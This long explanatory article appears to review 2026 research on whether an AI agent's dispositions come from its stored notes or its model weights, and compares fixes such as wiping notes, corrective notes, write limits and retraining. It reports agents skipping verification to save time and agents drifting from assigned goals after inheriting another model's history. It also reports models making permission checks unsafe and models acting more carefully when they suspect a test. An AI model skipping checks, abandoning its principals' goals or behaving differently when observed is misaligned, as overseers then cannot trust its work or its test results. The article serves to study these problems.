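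Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. Some agents set themselves projects, some ran experiments on their own thinking, and some philosophised about their own nature.

| Model | Projects | Experiments on its own thinking | Philosophy about its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
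| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Three of the six models each followed a single pattern every time. Distributing the 18 labels at random would produce three or more such models only about 1% of the time. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 behaved very differently under the same prompt, so at least part of the tendency probably came from the models.

The agents tended to start projects, but the projects differed. One GPT-5 agent repeatedly refined a design, while another built a system for organising knowledge. An o3 agent invented an algorithm based on ant trails. If its notes were wiped, the o3 agent would probably start another project, but not necessarily one involving ants. If the subject did change, a developer who searched the new notes for phrases from the old ones would conclude that the deletion had worked, even though the tendency to start projects had returned.

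Szeider set the models' randomness to zero or near zero where the software allowed, which makes repeated runs more alike and could exaggerate how strongly they converge. A human operator also answered the agents' messages. Claude Opus 4.1 sent almost eight messages per run, and in one run the operator's remark about being mortal led the agent to a new theory about finite games. The replies can explain less of o3's behavior because it sent fewer than one message per run. The runs were also short and show only which themes appear in the first ten cycles.

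A smaller experiment accidentally came close to deleting a note. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025), an agent based on Qwen3-4B chose its own tasks and kept a file between runs. Sometimes it failed to record that it had finished a task, and without that note, the same weights led it to choose the same task again in the next run. Over several runs without human input, the agent built a calculator, a password generator, a leap year checker and several programs to detect square numbers, all common exercises in training data.

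In this case, the notes had been reducing the model's tendency to repeat itself. The agent chose the most varied tasks when the researchers encouraged it to record each task, what it did and how it turned out. Deleting that record would presumably bring the repetition back. When a user asked for more novel tasks, the agent adjusted in the next run, but it did not save the request and the improvement soon faded. This is one of the few published examples of a tendency that returns because a note is missing, but Nachkov and colleagues give no counts, and a habit of writing calculators is at best a weak example of a value.

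### Conversations that drift towards a theme

Conversations between two copies of a model are related evidence. They involve no notes, but each reply becomes part of the input for the next, so small tendencies can build up in a similar way. In *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a post from February 2026, pairs of copies talked for 30 turns after an invitation to discuss anything. The themes differed between models, with GPT-5.2, for example, tending to turn to engineering and building things.

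In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) studied this more systematically with 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. They represented each reply as a list of numbers, adjusted for the topic, and compared where the models ended up. To score each model's separation, they divided the average squared distance between its final replies and those of the nearest other model by the spread of its own final replies. All eight models scored above one, which they take to mean that each has its own region.

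That threshold is too easy to pass. For two models $A$ and $B$ with centres $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ and spreads $W_A$ and $W_B$, the average squared distance between their replies is

$$\|\mu_A-\mu_B\|^2+W_A+W_B.$$

Dividing this by $W_A$ always gives at least one, and two models with identical replies would score two. The actual scores ranged from 1.50 to 4.08, and four of the eight were below two, so the score alone doesn't establish a separate region for every model. The repeated runs are better evidence, because conversations ended in similar places when Ko and Geiping reran selected debates with three different random seeds. Replacing the opposing roles with neutral ones also didn't change the general pattern.

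When Ko and Geiping paired different models, Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. An agent that works with other models after its notes are deleted may therefore develop different notes from an agent with the same weights that works alone.

A recurring theme is also weaker evidence of a value than it might seem. A comment on *models have some pretty funny attractor states* points out that small local habits can lead a conversation to a theme for which the model has no deeper preference. Ko and Geiping cite a similar explanation for why Claude Opus 4 tends to drift into gratitude and spiritual language when it talks to itself. Each copy may slightly amplify what the other has just written. To show that a theme reflects a value, researchers would have to see it affect the model's choices in unfamiliar tasks.

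### Agents that write nothing down

Some agents hardly use their notes, so a disposition in the weights has no way back into the notes. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) tested coding agents with a working memory tool and instructions that mentioned memory 32 times. In five runs that started with an empty store, no agent chose to save more than one note. In another run, the store already contained four notes relevant to the task, but the agent never used the memory tool in 114 turns.

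The agents in Szeider's study, by contrast, averaged 6 to 32 stored entries after ten cycles, depending on the model. Their prompt described the memory as part of how they existed, and they had no other work to do. The chance that a note returns therefore depends on the software and the task as well as on what the model would write.

Deleting an agent's notes may make it write fewer new ones. In only one run in *Delivery, Not Storage* did an agent look up a note, remove it once it was out of date and write a new one, and in that run the software had placed existing notes directly in the model's context. One run is very little evidence, but if the pattern holds, an agent with an empty store would be slower to start writing again than an agent with a full one. Its store could then stay empty for months while the weights continue to produce the same behaviour in every session.

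## How can one tell whether a value comes from the notes or the weights?

To find out where a value comes from, an experimenter has to change the agent's notes and its model separately and compare how the agent behaves, because reading the notes can't settle the question.

### Exchanging notes between models

In the simplest exchange experiment, two models each do the same tasks with and without the same notes. The rates below are invented and show how often each model skips a check on an unfamiliar task.

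| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| With the notes | 70% | 60% |
| Without notes | 10% | 8% |

The notes raise the rate by 60 percentage points in model A and by 52 in model B, or 56 on average. Using model A instead of model B raises it by 10 points with the notes and by 2 without them, or 6 on average. The interaction is the difference between the notes' effects in the two models:

$$(70-10)-(60-8)=8.$$

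Here, the behaviour depends mostly on the notes, whichever model reads them. Suppose instead that model A skips the check in 70% of runs with the notes and 62% without them, while model B skips it in 14% with them and 8% without. The notes add 7 points on average, the choice of model adds 55, and the interaction is 2 points. If the notes were deleted, model A would still skip the check in most runs.

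Model A with its notes shows the same 70% in both cases, so watching one agent at work can't distinguish the two cases. With 100 runs in each of the experiment's four groups in the first case, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points for each of the two average effects and 15 for the interaction. Getting the interaction's margin below 8 points would take about 370 runs per group.

Which model an interaction this small favors also depends on the scale. The notes raise model A's rate by more percentage points, but they multiply model B's rate by slightly more (7.5, compared with 7 for model A).

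Both models should read exactly the same text throughout. *Learning on the Job* (2026) does this by freezing the store that one model built and letting the other search it but not write to it. It compares each model with its own results without memory, since one model may be better at the tasks. An exchange of notes should also include runs with neutral notes of similar length, to control for prompt length.

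Comparing two versions of the same model, one with extra training and one without, is cleaner than comparing models from different companies, which differ in much more than one disposition. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026), an agent learned from its tasks both by updating its weights and by keeping a memory. The experimenters then tested it with both, with the new weights alone, and with the memory and the original weights. The fourth group, the original model with no memory, served as the baseline. On one set of tasks, this baseline scored 30.8% in one round of testing and 26.8% in another, although its weights were the same and it had no memory both times. All four groups should therefore be tested in the same round.

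### An exchange of facts

Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each write a memory from the same 48 invented histories and then answer questions using each memory. The models wrote either free-form notes or records with fixed fields. The correct answers were random codes, so neither model could know them from training, and a program could score the responses exactly.

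| Format and writer | Llama answers | Qwen answers |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form notes by Llama | 37.6% | 33.9% |
| Free-form notes by Qwen | 47.5% | 47.2% |
| Fixed-field records by Llama | 84.6% | 98.8% |
| Fixed-field records by Qwen | 84.5% | 98.8% |

With free-form notes, Qwen's notes raised accuracy by about 12 points on average, while it made only about 2 points' difference which model read them. With fixed-field records, the writer made almost no difference and the reader about 14 points. The models and histories were the same, so whether the memory or the model accounts for more of the difference depends partly on how the agent stores what it learns. (The reading method also differed between the formats.)

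The free-form notes differed because different models wrote them. In a preliminary check, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the evidence needed to answer the questions, and Llama's kept 64.5%. An exchange would lead us to attribute the 12 points to the notes, but if someone deleted Llama's notes and had Llama write new ones from the same histories, the new notes would probably be just as incomplete. The exchange measures the effect of existing notes and provides little evidence about whether the weights would produce them again.

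The study measured recall, which is far from a value, but it shows how an average can hide opposite effects. Goyal and Ray had planned to average the loss in recall from reading another model's notes over both directions. The average was close to zero because Llama's recall improved when it read Qwen's notes, while Qwen's fell when it read Llama's.

### An exchange of habits

*New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents go about their work. An agent bought six compatible products over six sessions, and a different model took over partway through. The new model received a complete record of the earlier sessions, including the first model's reasoning.

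One of the habits they measured was the length of search queries. With its own history, the small model Qwen3.5-4B used 3.8 words per query and the larger Qwen3.5-27B used 8.2. The researchers expressed the effect of an inherited history as a fraction of the distance between the two models:

$$\pi = \frac{v_{\text{inherited}} - v_{\text{own}}}{v_{\text{source}} - v_{\text{own}}}.$$

Here $v_{\text{own}}$ is the model's usual value, $v_{\text{source}}$ is that of the model that produced the history, and $v_{\text{inherited}}$ is the value the model shows after taking over that history. Zero means no change, and one means that the model has fully adopted the other's habit. The fraction was 0.94 for the small model and 0.85 for the large one, which gives these query lengths:

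| | Small model searches | Large model searches |
|---|---|---|
| Small model's history | 3.8 words | 4.5 words |
| Large model's history | 7.9 words | 8.2 words |

A habit that looked like a stable difference between two models depended almost entirely on what each had in its context. The history accounts for about four words of the difference and the model for about half a word.

The same happened with a habit closer to the speed example. The large model mentioned verifying or checking in 32% of its reasoning steps and the small one in 25%. When the large model was given the small model's history, its rate dropped to almost exactly 25%. These rates count words such as "confirm" and don't show whether the model checked anything.

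Agents' notes are usually shorter than a complete record, and summaries passed on much less than full records did. When the new model received summaries of the earlier sessions, the fraction for query length fell to 0.46 in the large model and was −0.17 in the small one, meaning that the small model's queries became slightly shorter than usual. With summaries, the large model mentioned checking more often than it did with its own full history, so the change of format itself had an effect.

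Besides the text, the new model inherited the earlier purchases and the remaining budget, which could also influence how it searched. Choi and colleagues partly addressed this for task performance by comparing only runs with the same successes and failures before the change of model. The overall pattern remained, though they ran each condition only once.

### An exchange of personas and memories

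In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) had fifty agents talk to each other on simulated social media. All ran on Qwen3.5-122B, and each had a persona in its prompt and kept its own memories. The researchers added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona and swapped personas and memories between it and each of twenty ordinary agents in turn.

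They tested copies of the resulting agents on 40 tasks and calculated how far each was from the average ordinary agent. On their scale, 0 is that average and 1 is the most extreme result for the authoritarian agent.

| | Ordinary memory | Authoritarian agent's memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary persona | 0.187 | 0.604 |
| Authoritarian persona | 0.567 | 0.898 |

The memory adds 0.37 on average across the two personas, and the persona adds 0.34 on average across the two memories. The interaction is −0.09, so the two together have slightly less effect than the sum of the effects each has alone. This may be an artefact of the scale, because distances in different directions don't simply add.

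An agent's accumulated notes can matter as much as the description of who it is. But every agent ran on the same weights, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the notes from that of the weights. All the unusual memories also came from one agent, which wrote them under its authoritarian persona.

The researchers also swapped agents' memories and conversation histories in a running world. One ordinary agent had taken 49 actions in 24 hours when left alone, but took none with the authoritarian agent's memory and history. The authoritarian agent had already fallen silent, so the ordinary agent mostly picked up its inactivity.

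Across six such transplants, swapping personas changed how active agents were about as much as swapping memories and histories did. But whether agents preferred private messages or public posts depended almost entirely on the memory and history. A wipe may therefore remove some of an agent's dispositions and leave others in place.

### A test for return

An exchange compares agents at one moment, whereas a developer who deletes a note also wants to know whether it will come back. The second question needs a test that runs for many sessions. It starts with identical copies of one agent and divides them into four groups:

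- Some copies keep their notes.
- Some lose their notes and return to the same environment, with the same users, tasks and feedback.
- Some lose their notes and work in a neutral environment, where nobody mentions time and hurrying brings no advantage.
- Some lose their notes and return to the same environment but cannot write new ones.

At intervals, the experimenter copies each agent and gives the copy unfamiliar tasks. Alisch and colleagues tested their agents this way to keep the tests out of the original agents' memories.

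The table shows the expected number of skipped checks per 100 tasks in the speed example. Where there are two numbers, the first is for just after the wipe and the second is for many sessions later.

| Where the value comes from | Notes kept | Wiped, same environment | Wiped, neutral environment | Wiped, no writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The old notes only | 60 | 5, then 5 | 5, then 5 | 5, then 5 |
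| Relearning | 60 | 5, then 60 | 5, then 5 | 5, then 5 |
| A weak tendency in the weights that notes strengthen | 60 | 12, then 60 | 12, then 60 | 12, then 12 |
| The weights alone | 60 | 60, then 60 | 60, then 60 | 60, then 60 |

Results will often be mixed. If the rate climbs from 12 to 60 in the same environment but only to 30 in the neutral one, the users' remarks and the weights both contribute. A rise in the group that cannot write notes suggests a problem with the test, such as a second store that the experimenter missed. If the rate also falls in the group that keeps its notes, something other than the deletion is affecting it, perhaps an update to the model by the provider.

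The experimenter should also read the new notes and run a neutral model in the neutral environment to check that the environment itself doesn't cause haste.

Alisch and colleagues came close to running the second group. They started the same world ten times with empty memories and recorded which pairs of agents formed lasting contacts. Twenty-three pairs did so in at least four of the ten runs, compared with about 12 expected if each agent had kept its number of partners but chosen them at random. Some relationships therefore tend to return after a complete wipe.

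The recurrence could come from the model, the personas or the other agents, all of which were the same each time. The model seems to matter, because the same personas running on Llama 4 Scout showed no such excess in ten worlds.

How long an effect lasts can also depend on the task. In *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026), agents rewrote a running summary as they worked. The experimenters replaced the summary once, either with one from a different task or, in a comparison group, with its initial text. In a key-finding task, agents given the wrong summary first looked where the other task's key had been, and they did worse than the comparison group for the rest of the task, even though they rewrote the summary several times. In a card-counting task, the wrong summary determined the agents' answers only until the next rewrite, which moved the answers partly back towards the right counts. A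 single test just after the replacement would have missed this difference.

### How many sessions the test needs

Suppose an experimenter runs 60 sessions that each start with an empty store, and the agent never writes the deleted note again. If the chance of writing it in one session is $a$, the chance of seeing no return in $n$ sessions is $(1-a)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest return rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

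$$a = 1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 60 sessions, this is 4.9%. Dividing 3 by the number of sessions gives nearly the same answer.

| Return rate to rule out | Sessions needed with no return |
|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 |
| 5% or more | 59 |
| 1% or more | 299 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 |

A rate of 4.9% per session matters because notes accumulate. At this rate, an agent has a 63% chance of writing the note at least once in twenty sessions. If it then loses the note in only 2% of sessions, the two-state model predicts that the note will be present 71% of the time in the long run. So even if the note doesn't return in sixty sessions, the deletion may still eventually fail for most agents.

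The sessions must also be independent. Sixty consecutive sessions of one agent share a history, so an early note about careful work could suppress the bad note in all later sessions. Sixty copies that each run one session from an empty store avoid this problem, but they cannot show a tendency that builds over several sessions. The full test therefore needs many separate agents that each run for many sessions.

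Comparing two groups takes more data than finding no returns in one of them. If the value has a 20% chance of returning per session in the same environment and a 5% chance in the neutral one, the experimenter needs about 75 sessions per group, each starting from an empty store, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Distinguishing a rate of 12 skipped checks per 100 tasks from a rate of 5 per 100 takes about 250 tasks per group.

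Alisch and colleagues showed with their own data that a small test can miss an effect. When they repeated their analysis with random sets of five of their ten worlds, the excess of returning pairs was usually no longer statistically significant.

### Errors that look like an answer

If the deletion misses a summary that the agent still reads, the rate of skipped checks stays high in all three wiped groups, just as it would if the value came from the weights. Comparing the wiped agent with a newly installed one that has the same weights and software can distinguish the two cases. If the new agent skips 5 checks per 100 tasks and the wiped agent skips 60, the wipe was incomplete.

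Records of past work can also contain hidden copies of a value. *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (2026) tests guidance retrieved from memory and records of the work an agent did while following it, separately and together, and reports that the two are complementary. Deleting the guidance but keeping the records may therefore remove only part of the guidance's effect.

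The test software can also keep copies of earlier responses. Before their main experiment, Goyal and Ray checked that scores fell to the minimum without memory and recovered when they supplied the right evidence. Through these and similar checks, they found four bugs, including one that reused stored responses in repetitions that should have been fresh.

Noisy judges cause a different problem. Suppose an AI judge recognises 90% of skipped checks but also reports one in 5% of careful runs. A true rate of 70% then appears as 64.5%, and a true rate of 10% as 13.5%, so a real difference of 60 points shrinks to 51. In the return test, the same false alarm rate would produce at least one apparent return in 60 clean sessions about 95% of the time. The experimenter can measure both error rates on runs that people have labelled and correct for them:

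$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{reported rate} - 0.05}{0.90 - 0.05}.$$

This correction assumes that the judge makes the same errors in every group. If the judge mistakes one model's terse style for haste, it creates a false difference between models. If it can see the notes, the notes may bias its ratings toward what they suggest.

The agent's own randomness also adds noise. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces it by restoring the agent to its exact state before an action and rerunning it from there, once with all its memories and once with the suspect part of one memory removed. It repeats this and takes a majority vote. This works well for finding a planted instruction but less well for a disposition, because a majority vote over a large enough sample would miss a note that changes the action in 40% of runs. Testing one note at a time can also miss a value that thirty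 notes support together, since the other 29 remain.

Deleting an agent's notes could look more effective than it is if the model recognises that it is being tested. An agent with no notes and a tidy, invented task has little reason to think that anyone depends on the result, whereas an agent with its notes reads about real colleagues and deadlines. If the model is more careful when it suspects a test, the wiped agent will skip fewer checks even if deleting its notes did not remove the value. Giving the wiped agent neutral notes about the same colleagues and using tasks from real work would reduce this risk.

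Test tasks can also be too close to the deleted note. If a lesson told the agent to reconcile invoices in one pass, deleting it may well change how the agent handles invoices but leave it just as hasty with contracts. In *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?*, memory transferred much less well to a different set of questions than to a different model. So the effect of notes on tasks like those they came from is a poor guide to their effect elsewhere. To test for a value, the experimenter needs tasks from several fields that neither mention time nor share the note's wording.

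### When notes and weights interact

Even a perfect exchange may not trace the value to the notes or the weights alone. Suppose model A skips the check in 70% of runs with the notes and 10% without them, while model B skips it in 12% with them and 8% without. Skipping the check is common only when model A reads these notes.

The rate is 62 points higher for model A with notes than for model B without them. If the experimenter adds the notes first, they account for 4 points and the change of model for 58. If the experimenter changes the model first, it accounts for 2 points and the notes for 60. Averaging over both orders, which game theory calls the Shapley value, gives 32 points for the notes and 30 for the model. These averages don't predict the result of any change the developer might make. For example, deleting model A's notes would lower the rate by 60 points, and replacing model A with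 model B while keeping the notes would lower it by 58.

Most of the behaviour requires both the notes and the weights, so asking which of them contains it has no useful answer. One can still determine exactly how deleting the notes changes model A's behaviour, how the same notes change model B's, and whether model A writes them again.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found an interaction between an agent's history and its model. Agents in a simulated stock market were prompted to maximise profit, while messages pressed them to reduce emissions instead. GPT-4o-mini gradually abandoned the profit goal, but the newer models kept to it for 30 steps. The newer models then took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, without extended reasoning, continued to drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the profit goal. Qwen3-235B's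 drift needed both the inherited history and a model susceptible to it.

Choi and colleagues' shopping agents show the same pattern in how often they ended a session without buying anything. The large model failed this way in about 1% of sessions with its own history, but in about 14% with the small model's history. The small model failed in 17% of sessions with its own history and about 15% with the large model's. The low failure rate therefore required both the large model and its history.

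A measured interaction can also depend on the prompt and the model. In one of Menon and colleagues' tests, GPT-5-mini resisted the inherited drift consistently only when the prompt stated that the agent had to use its whole budget, including the money in stocks it already held. In another, they reversed the goal in the system prompt but kept the agent's own earlier work. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal at once, but Qwen3-235B and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning kept pursuing the old one. When Tallam restored a self-description, 68% of the shift survived, but that figure might therefore have been much smaller or larger with a different model.

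## Should one delete the notes, edit them or retrain the model?

A company that wants to stop its agent from hurrying has five main remedies. Hurrying can return in three ways, and the remedies differ in which of these they block, who can carry them out and how much they cost.

| Remedy | Who can do it | When it takes effect | Main cost | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full wipe | Usually the user or the account's owner | Next session | Every useful note, including lessons about care | Residue, if it reaches every copy |
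| Selective deletion | Usually the user | Next session | Time spent finding all the related notes | Residue, but only in the notes the user finds |
| Corrected note | The user, or the agent on request | Next session | Space in the context, and perhaps too much caution | Relearning and regeneration, partly, while the agent follows it |
| Limits on writing | The developer, though users can often switch memory off | Next time the agent would write | Useful lessons that the agent no longer saves | Relearning and regeneration through notes |
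| Changed weights | The model's maker, or a developer who can train the model | After training and testing | Computing, and possible damage to other abilities | Regeneration, if the training works |

No single remedy reliably blocks all three. A user can try the first three remedies in an afternoon, and can undo them if they save a copy of the notes first.

### Asking the agent to forget

Many users will never open a memory file and will just tell the agent to forget something. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, wrote 50 long conversations containing 135 such requests. Each had a twin in which small talk replaced the request, so that a system could not get credit for forgetting something it had never stored. They tested six memory systems and a setup that kept the whole conversation in the model's context.

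A system passed a request only if the agent stopped giving the information, withstood five kinds of attempt to extract it, still knew three unrelated facts, and could learn a new fact of the same kind. The best system passed 2 of the 135 requests, and most systems passed none.

This standard is demanding, since an agent that answered each of 13 questions correctly 90% of the time, independently, would pass only about a quarter of requests. But the scores on direct questions were also low. With the model GPT-5.6 Luna, the memory system Mem0 handled 8.5% of direct questions correctly after a request. The best of the six systems, LangMem, handled 38% correctly with that model and 41% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

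In most cases the request didn't change the stored notes. The simplest system saved it as part of the conversation. LangMem can remove notes during a conversation, but this feature is off by default, and the researchers had to switch it on. They never deleted notes by hand, so these results aren't evidence against opening the memory settings and removing the line there.

Some systems also lost information that nobody had asked them to forget. With GPT-5.6 Luna, LangMem deleted a user's street address and answered only 20% of the questions about unrelated facts. The requests to forget didn't cause all of this loss, because LangMem recalled only about half of the tested facts even in conversations without any request. With DeepSeek, it answered 74% of the questions about unrelated facts. The setup that kept the whole conversation couldn't lose anything, but with DeepSeek it often answered that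 it had no information, which accounted for 66 of its 81 failures on unrelated facts.

Requests to forget a whole category or period were among the hardest, because they cover many entries. A request to stop putting speed first would probably be hard for the same reason, since the preference may be spread over dozens of lessons.

Xie and colleagues also tested whether an agent that had been asked to forget a fact could still learn a new one of the same kind, such as a different study plan. It could in at least 71% of cases in every setup. They call this relearning, but it is different from the return of a deleted note. The agent would presumably also have learned the old fact again if the user had repeated it, though they didn't test this.

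### Starting again or repairing what is there

Once a store of notes has gone bad, someone has to either improve it or restore an earlier version. No published experiment compares the two options for values. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, compared them for small programs that check whether an agent has permission before it acts. Language models repeatedly revised these programs, usually to make them more efficient. A typical change was to reuse an earlier permission instead of checking again, which is unsafe if someone has since withdrawn it.

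GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each proposed two repairs for each of 42 programs that had become unsafe. Both repairs failed the tests for 6 of the programs with GPT and 8 with Claude. In those cases, returning to the original always restored safety, while keeping the failed program never did.

The contrast is this large because of the experiment's design. The program that was kept had just failed its tests, while the originals were correct from the start. The experiment does show how often a capable model produced no working repair, which was 14% of the time for GPT and 19% for Claude. A system that keeps its current version when every repair fails will go on running something already known to be unsafe.

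The starting point also affected the repairs. After three weaker models revised the same 42 programs for six rounds, 14 programs were still unsafe when the models worked from the current version, compared with one when they worked from the original. The starting point hardly mattered for the two stronger models. GPT left no unsafe programs either way, and Claude left one when working from the current version and none when working from the original.

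A third comparison bears more directly on whether the weights write a value back. The models started with correct programs for obtaining a user's consent and revised them for twelve rounds.

| What the model revised in each round | Unsafe at some point | Unsafe at the end |
|---|---|---|
| The latest version | 63 of 72 | 48 of 72 |
| The original | 61 of 72 | 7 of 72 |

Returning to the original every round barely changed how often the models introduced an error, but most of the errors no longer lasted. Deleting an agent's notes might have a similar effect, because later lessons would no longer build on a bad one.

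Restoring an earlier version can preserve some of the gains. In another condition, any earlier version that passed the current tests could replace a program that failed. All 288 of these histories ended with a correct program, and the programs still took 43.5% less computation to run than the originals on average. The equivalent for an agent would be to keep dated copies of its notes and restore one with which it still checks its work on unfamiliar tasks.

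However, restoring an old copy is safe only if it passes the current tests. When Zhang and colleagues added a requirement that every earlier version failed, including the original, they had no safe version to restore. The best option was to pause until a repair passed. The repair took one round in 23 of 24 histories and two rounds in the other.

These were programs, not values. A restored program runs the same code every time, but a model will interpret restored notes and write more.

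### A corrected note or no note

Instead of deleting the note "Speed matters more than checking", the company could replace it with "Check the result before reporting that a job is finished." The main argument for replacing it is that the new note can counteract any preference for speed in the model's weights, which an empty store can't do.

How much a corrective note helps depends on how strong the prior in the weights is. Suppose the note divides the odds of skipping a check by ten. An agent that skips 12 checks per 100 tasks with an empty store would then skip about 1. For an agent that skips 60, the odds would fall from 60 to 40 to 6 to 40, or about 13 skipped checks per 100 tasks. The note therefore helps even if the value is entirely in the weights, in which case deleting notes achieves nothing. But it works only while the agent reads it, and without it the second agent would go back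 to skipping 60.

A corrective note can also affect which notes the agent writes next. In the earlier model of notes that reinforce themselves, the software loaded three random lessons and the agent followed the majority. Suppose that one of the three is now always the corrective note, and that the software protects it from rewriting. Speed then wins only if both of the other lessons favour it, which has probability $s^2$, where $s$ is the share of the agent's own lessons that favour speed. If $u$ is the chance that the agent writes a speed lesson unprompted, the chance that its next lesson favours speed becomes

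$$f(s) = u + (0.95-u)\,s^2.$$

The table shows where the share settles if the company deletes every speed lesson, and where it settles if the company deletes nothing and adds the protected note.

| Chance of an unprompted speed lesson | Delete every speed lesson | Delete nothing, add the protected note |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 5% |
| 15% | 94% | 17% |
| 60% | 95% | 86% |

In the first row, either deleting the notes or adding a permanent correction works. In the second, deletion fails, but a single permanent correction outweighs the weak tendency. In the third, the tendency is too strong for the correction. The numbers are invented, and a real model doesn't count votes, but the second row shows when a correction has the clearest advantage over deletion.

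The argument for deletion is that it leaves no text for the agent to misread. Removing the case histories made Shao and colleagues' agents much safer than labelling the histories as reference only. A correction such as "don't put speed before checking" keeps the old preference in the model's context, and memory software that shortens notes could drop the "don't". Stating what the agent should do, without mentioning the old preference, would be safer. Even a well-worded correction can go too far, as when refusal records made Zhao and colleagues' agents fail more harmless tasks.

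Correcting a note also often leaves the old one in place. The systems that Xie and colleagues tested handled requests to replace a fact more easily than any other kind. With the two stronger models, every system gave the new answer at least 62% of the time. But when the researchers tried to extract the old fact, no system withheld it in more than 31% of attempts. An agent with two conflicting notes may follow either one.

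Deleting and correcting therefore work better together. The user deletes the old line and whatever the agent derived from it, then adds the correction where the agent cannot change it. An agent can also write such a correction itself, but users can't count on that. In one case, a later session of Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged a harmful note as malicious.

### Limiting what the agent may write

In the two-state model, limits on writing lower $a$, the chance of writing the note, and a regular review that deletes bad notes raises $b$, the chance of losing it. In the example with $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.05$, the note is present 80% of the time in the long run. A filter that stops nine out of ten such notes lowers $a$ to 0.02, and the long-run level becomes

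$$\frac{0.02}{0.02+0.05} \approx 29\%.$$

A review that raises $b$ to 0.5 gives the same 29% without a filter, because the level depends only on the ratio of $a$ to $b$. Using the filter and the review together lowers it to about 4%. A filter that sounds strict can therefore leave the note in place more than a quarter of the time if no review removes what gets through.

The filter also has to recognise a note that expresses the value. It could easily catch "Speed matters more than checking", but it would probably let through thirty lessons that each describe a shortcut that worked. The developer could instead allow only certain kinds of notes, such as facts about the company and the commands it uses, and keep everything about how to work in a file that only people can edit. The agent would then lose its good lessons about how to work along with the bad ones.

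Limits on writing don't remove notes already in the store, so the company would need to delete those first. The limits also don't change what the agent does without notes. If the weights carry the preference for speed, an agent with no memory will still skip the bank statement.

### Changing the weights

Training is the only one of the five remedies that changes the prior. A company that rents a model often can't train it, or can train only an add-on. Researchers have mostly studied how to remove facts, and the results are not very encouraging.

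*Can Agents Truly Forget?* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on two small models that had learned facts about 200 invented authors. The researchers used three methods to make the models forget ten of these authors. They scored each answer by how many words it shared with the correct one. Before the erasure, the models scored about the same on all authors.

| Model and method | Score on the ten authors, before and after | Score on the other authors, before and after |
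|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, gradient difference | 49.8, then 43.5 | 50.2, then 48.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, negative preference optimisation | 49.8, then 27.0 | 50.2, then 34.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, KL minimisation | 43.6, then 16.8 | 43.4, then 19.1 |

Gradient difference trains the model away from the unwanted answers and towards the other answers at the same time. It removed little from Llama and did little damage. The other two methods in the table removed much more of what the models knew about the ten authors, but also a large part of what they knew about everyone else.

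The researchers then connected the models to a memory. The score on the ten authors rose in five of the six combinations of model and method, and for Qwen with KL minimisation it rose from 16.8 to 30.1. The paper concludes that memory can restore answers that training removed. But according to a caption in the same paper, the memory held no record of the ten authors. If that is right, the notes about other people must have either prompted something still in the weights or helped the model write answers in the expected style. The average score on the other authors also rose, from 34.9 to 56.8, which fits the second explanation. In either case, the scores without memory were a poor guide to how the complete agent would answer, so a developer who erases something from a model should test it again with its notes and tools connected.

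A model can also stop stating a fact while retaining much of what it learned. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B on twenty invented facts, one after another, including that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. When the training for each fact only repeated a statement of it, the model could answer just 1% of questions about the earlier facts by the end.

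They then measured how likely the model was to produce a sentence stating each fact. Let $\ell_0$ be the log-probability of the sentence before the model learned the fact, $\ell_1$ just after, and $\ell_2$ at the end of all twenty. The share of the gain that remained is

$$r = \frac{\ell_2-\ell_0}{\ell_1-\ell_0}.$$

In 54 cases, counting the same fact separately in different training runs, the model failed every question about a fact. The median share of the log-probability gain from training that remained in these cases was 69%. To use invented numbers, if training had raised a sentence's log-probability from −30 to −20, keeping 69% of that gain would leave it at −23.1. The sentence would then be about 22 times less likely than just after training, but still about 1,000 times more likely than before the model had seen the fact.

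The model seems to have given newer facts in place of the old ones, since 69% of its wrong answers contained something it had learned later. The old facts were overwritten by accident, so the result doesn't show how well deliberate erasure works. O'Neill and colleagues also did not show that anyone could recover the old answers. Still, the result means that a model's failure to express something is weak evidence that training has removed it.

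With more varied examples, the model retained far more of the earlier facts, but after twenty rounds of training its score on 100 unrelated questions had dropped from 81% to 62%.

### Why erased concepts come back

Developers often train a model further after correcting it, and this can undo the correction even if the new training is unrelated. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, studied this in two-layer networks, where they could see directly what each weight did. The networks learned to recognise certain combinations of inputs, each standing for a concept. The researchers erased one concept from a network, then trained it on the others.

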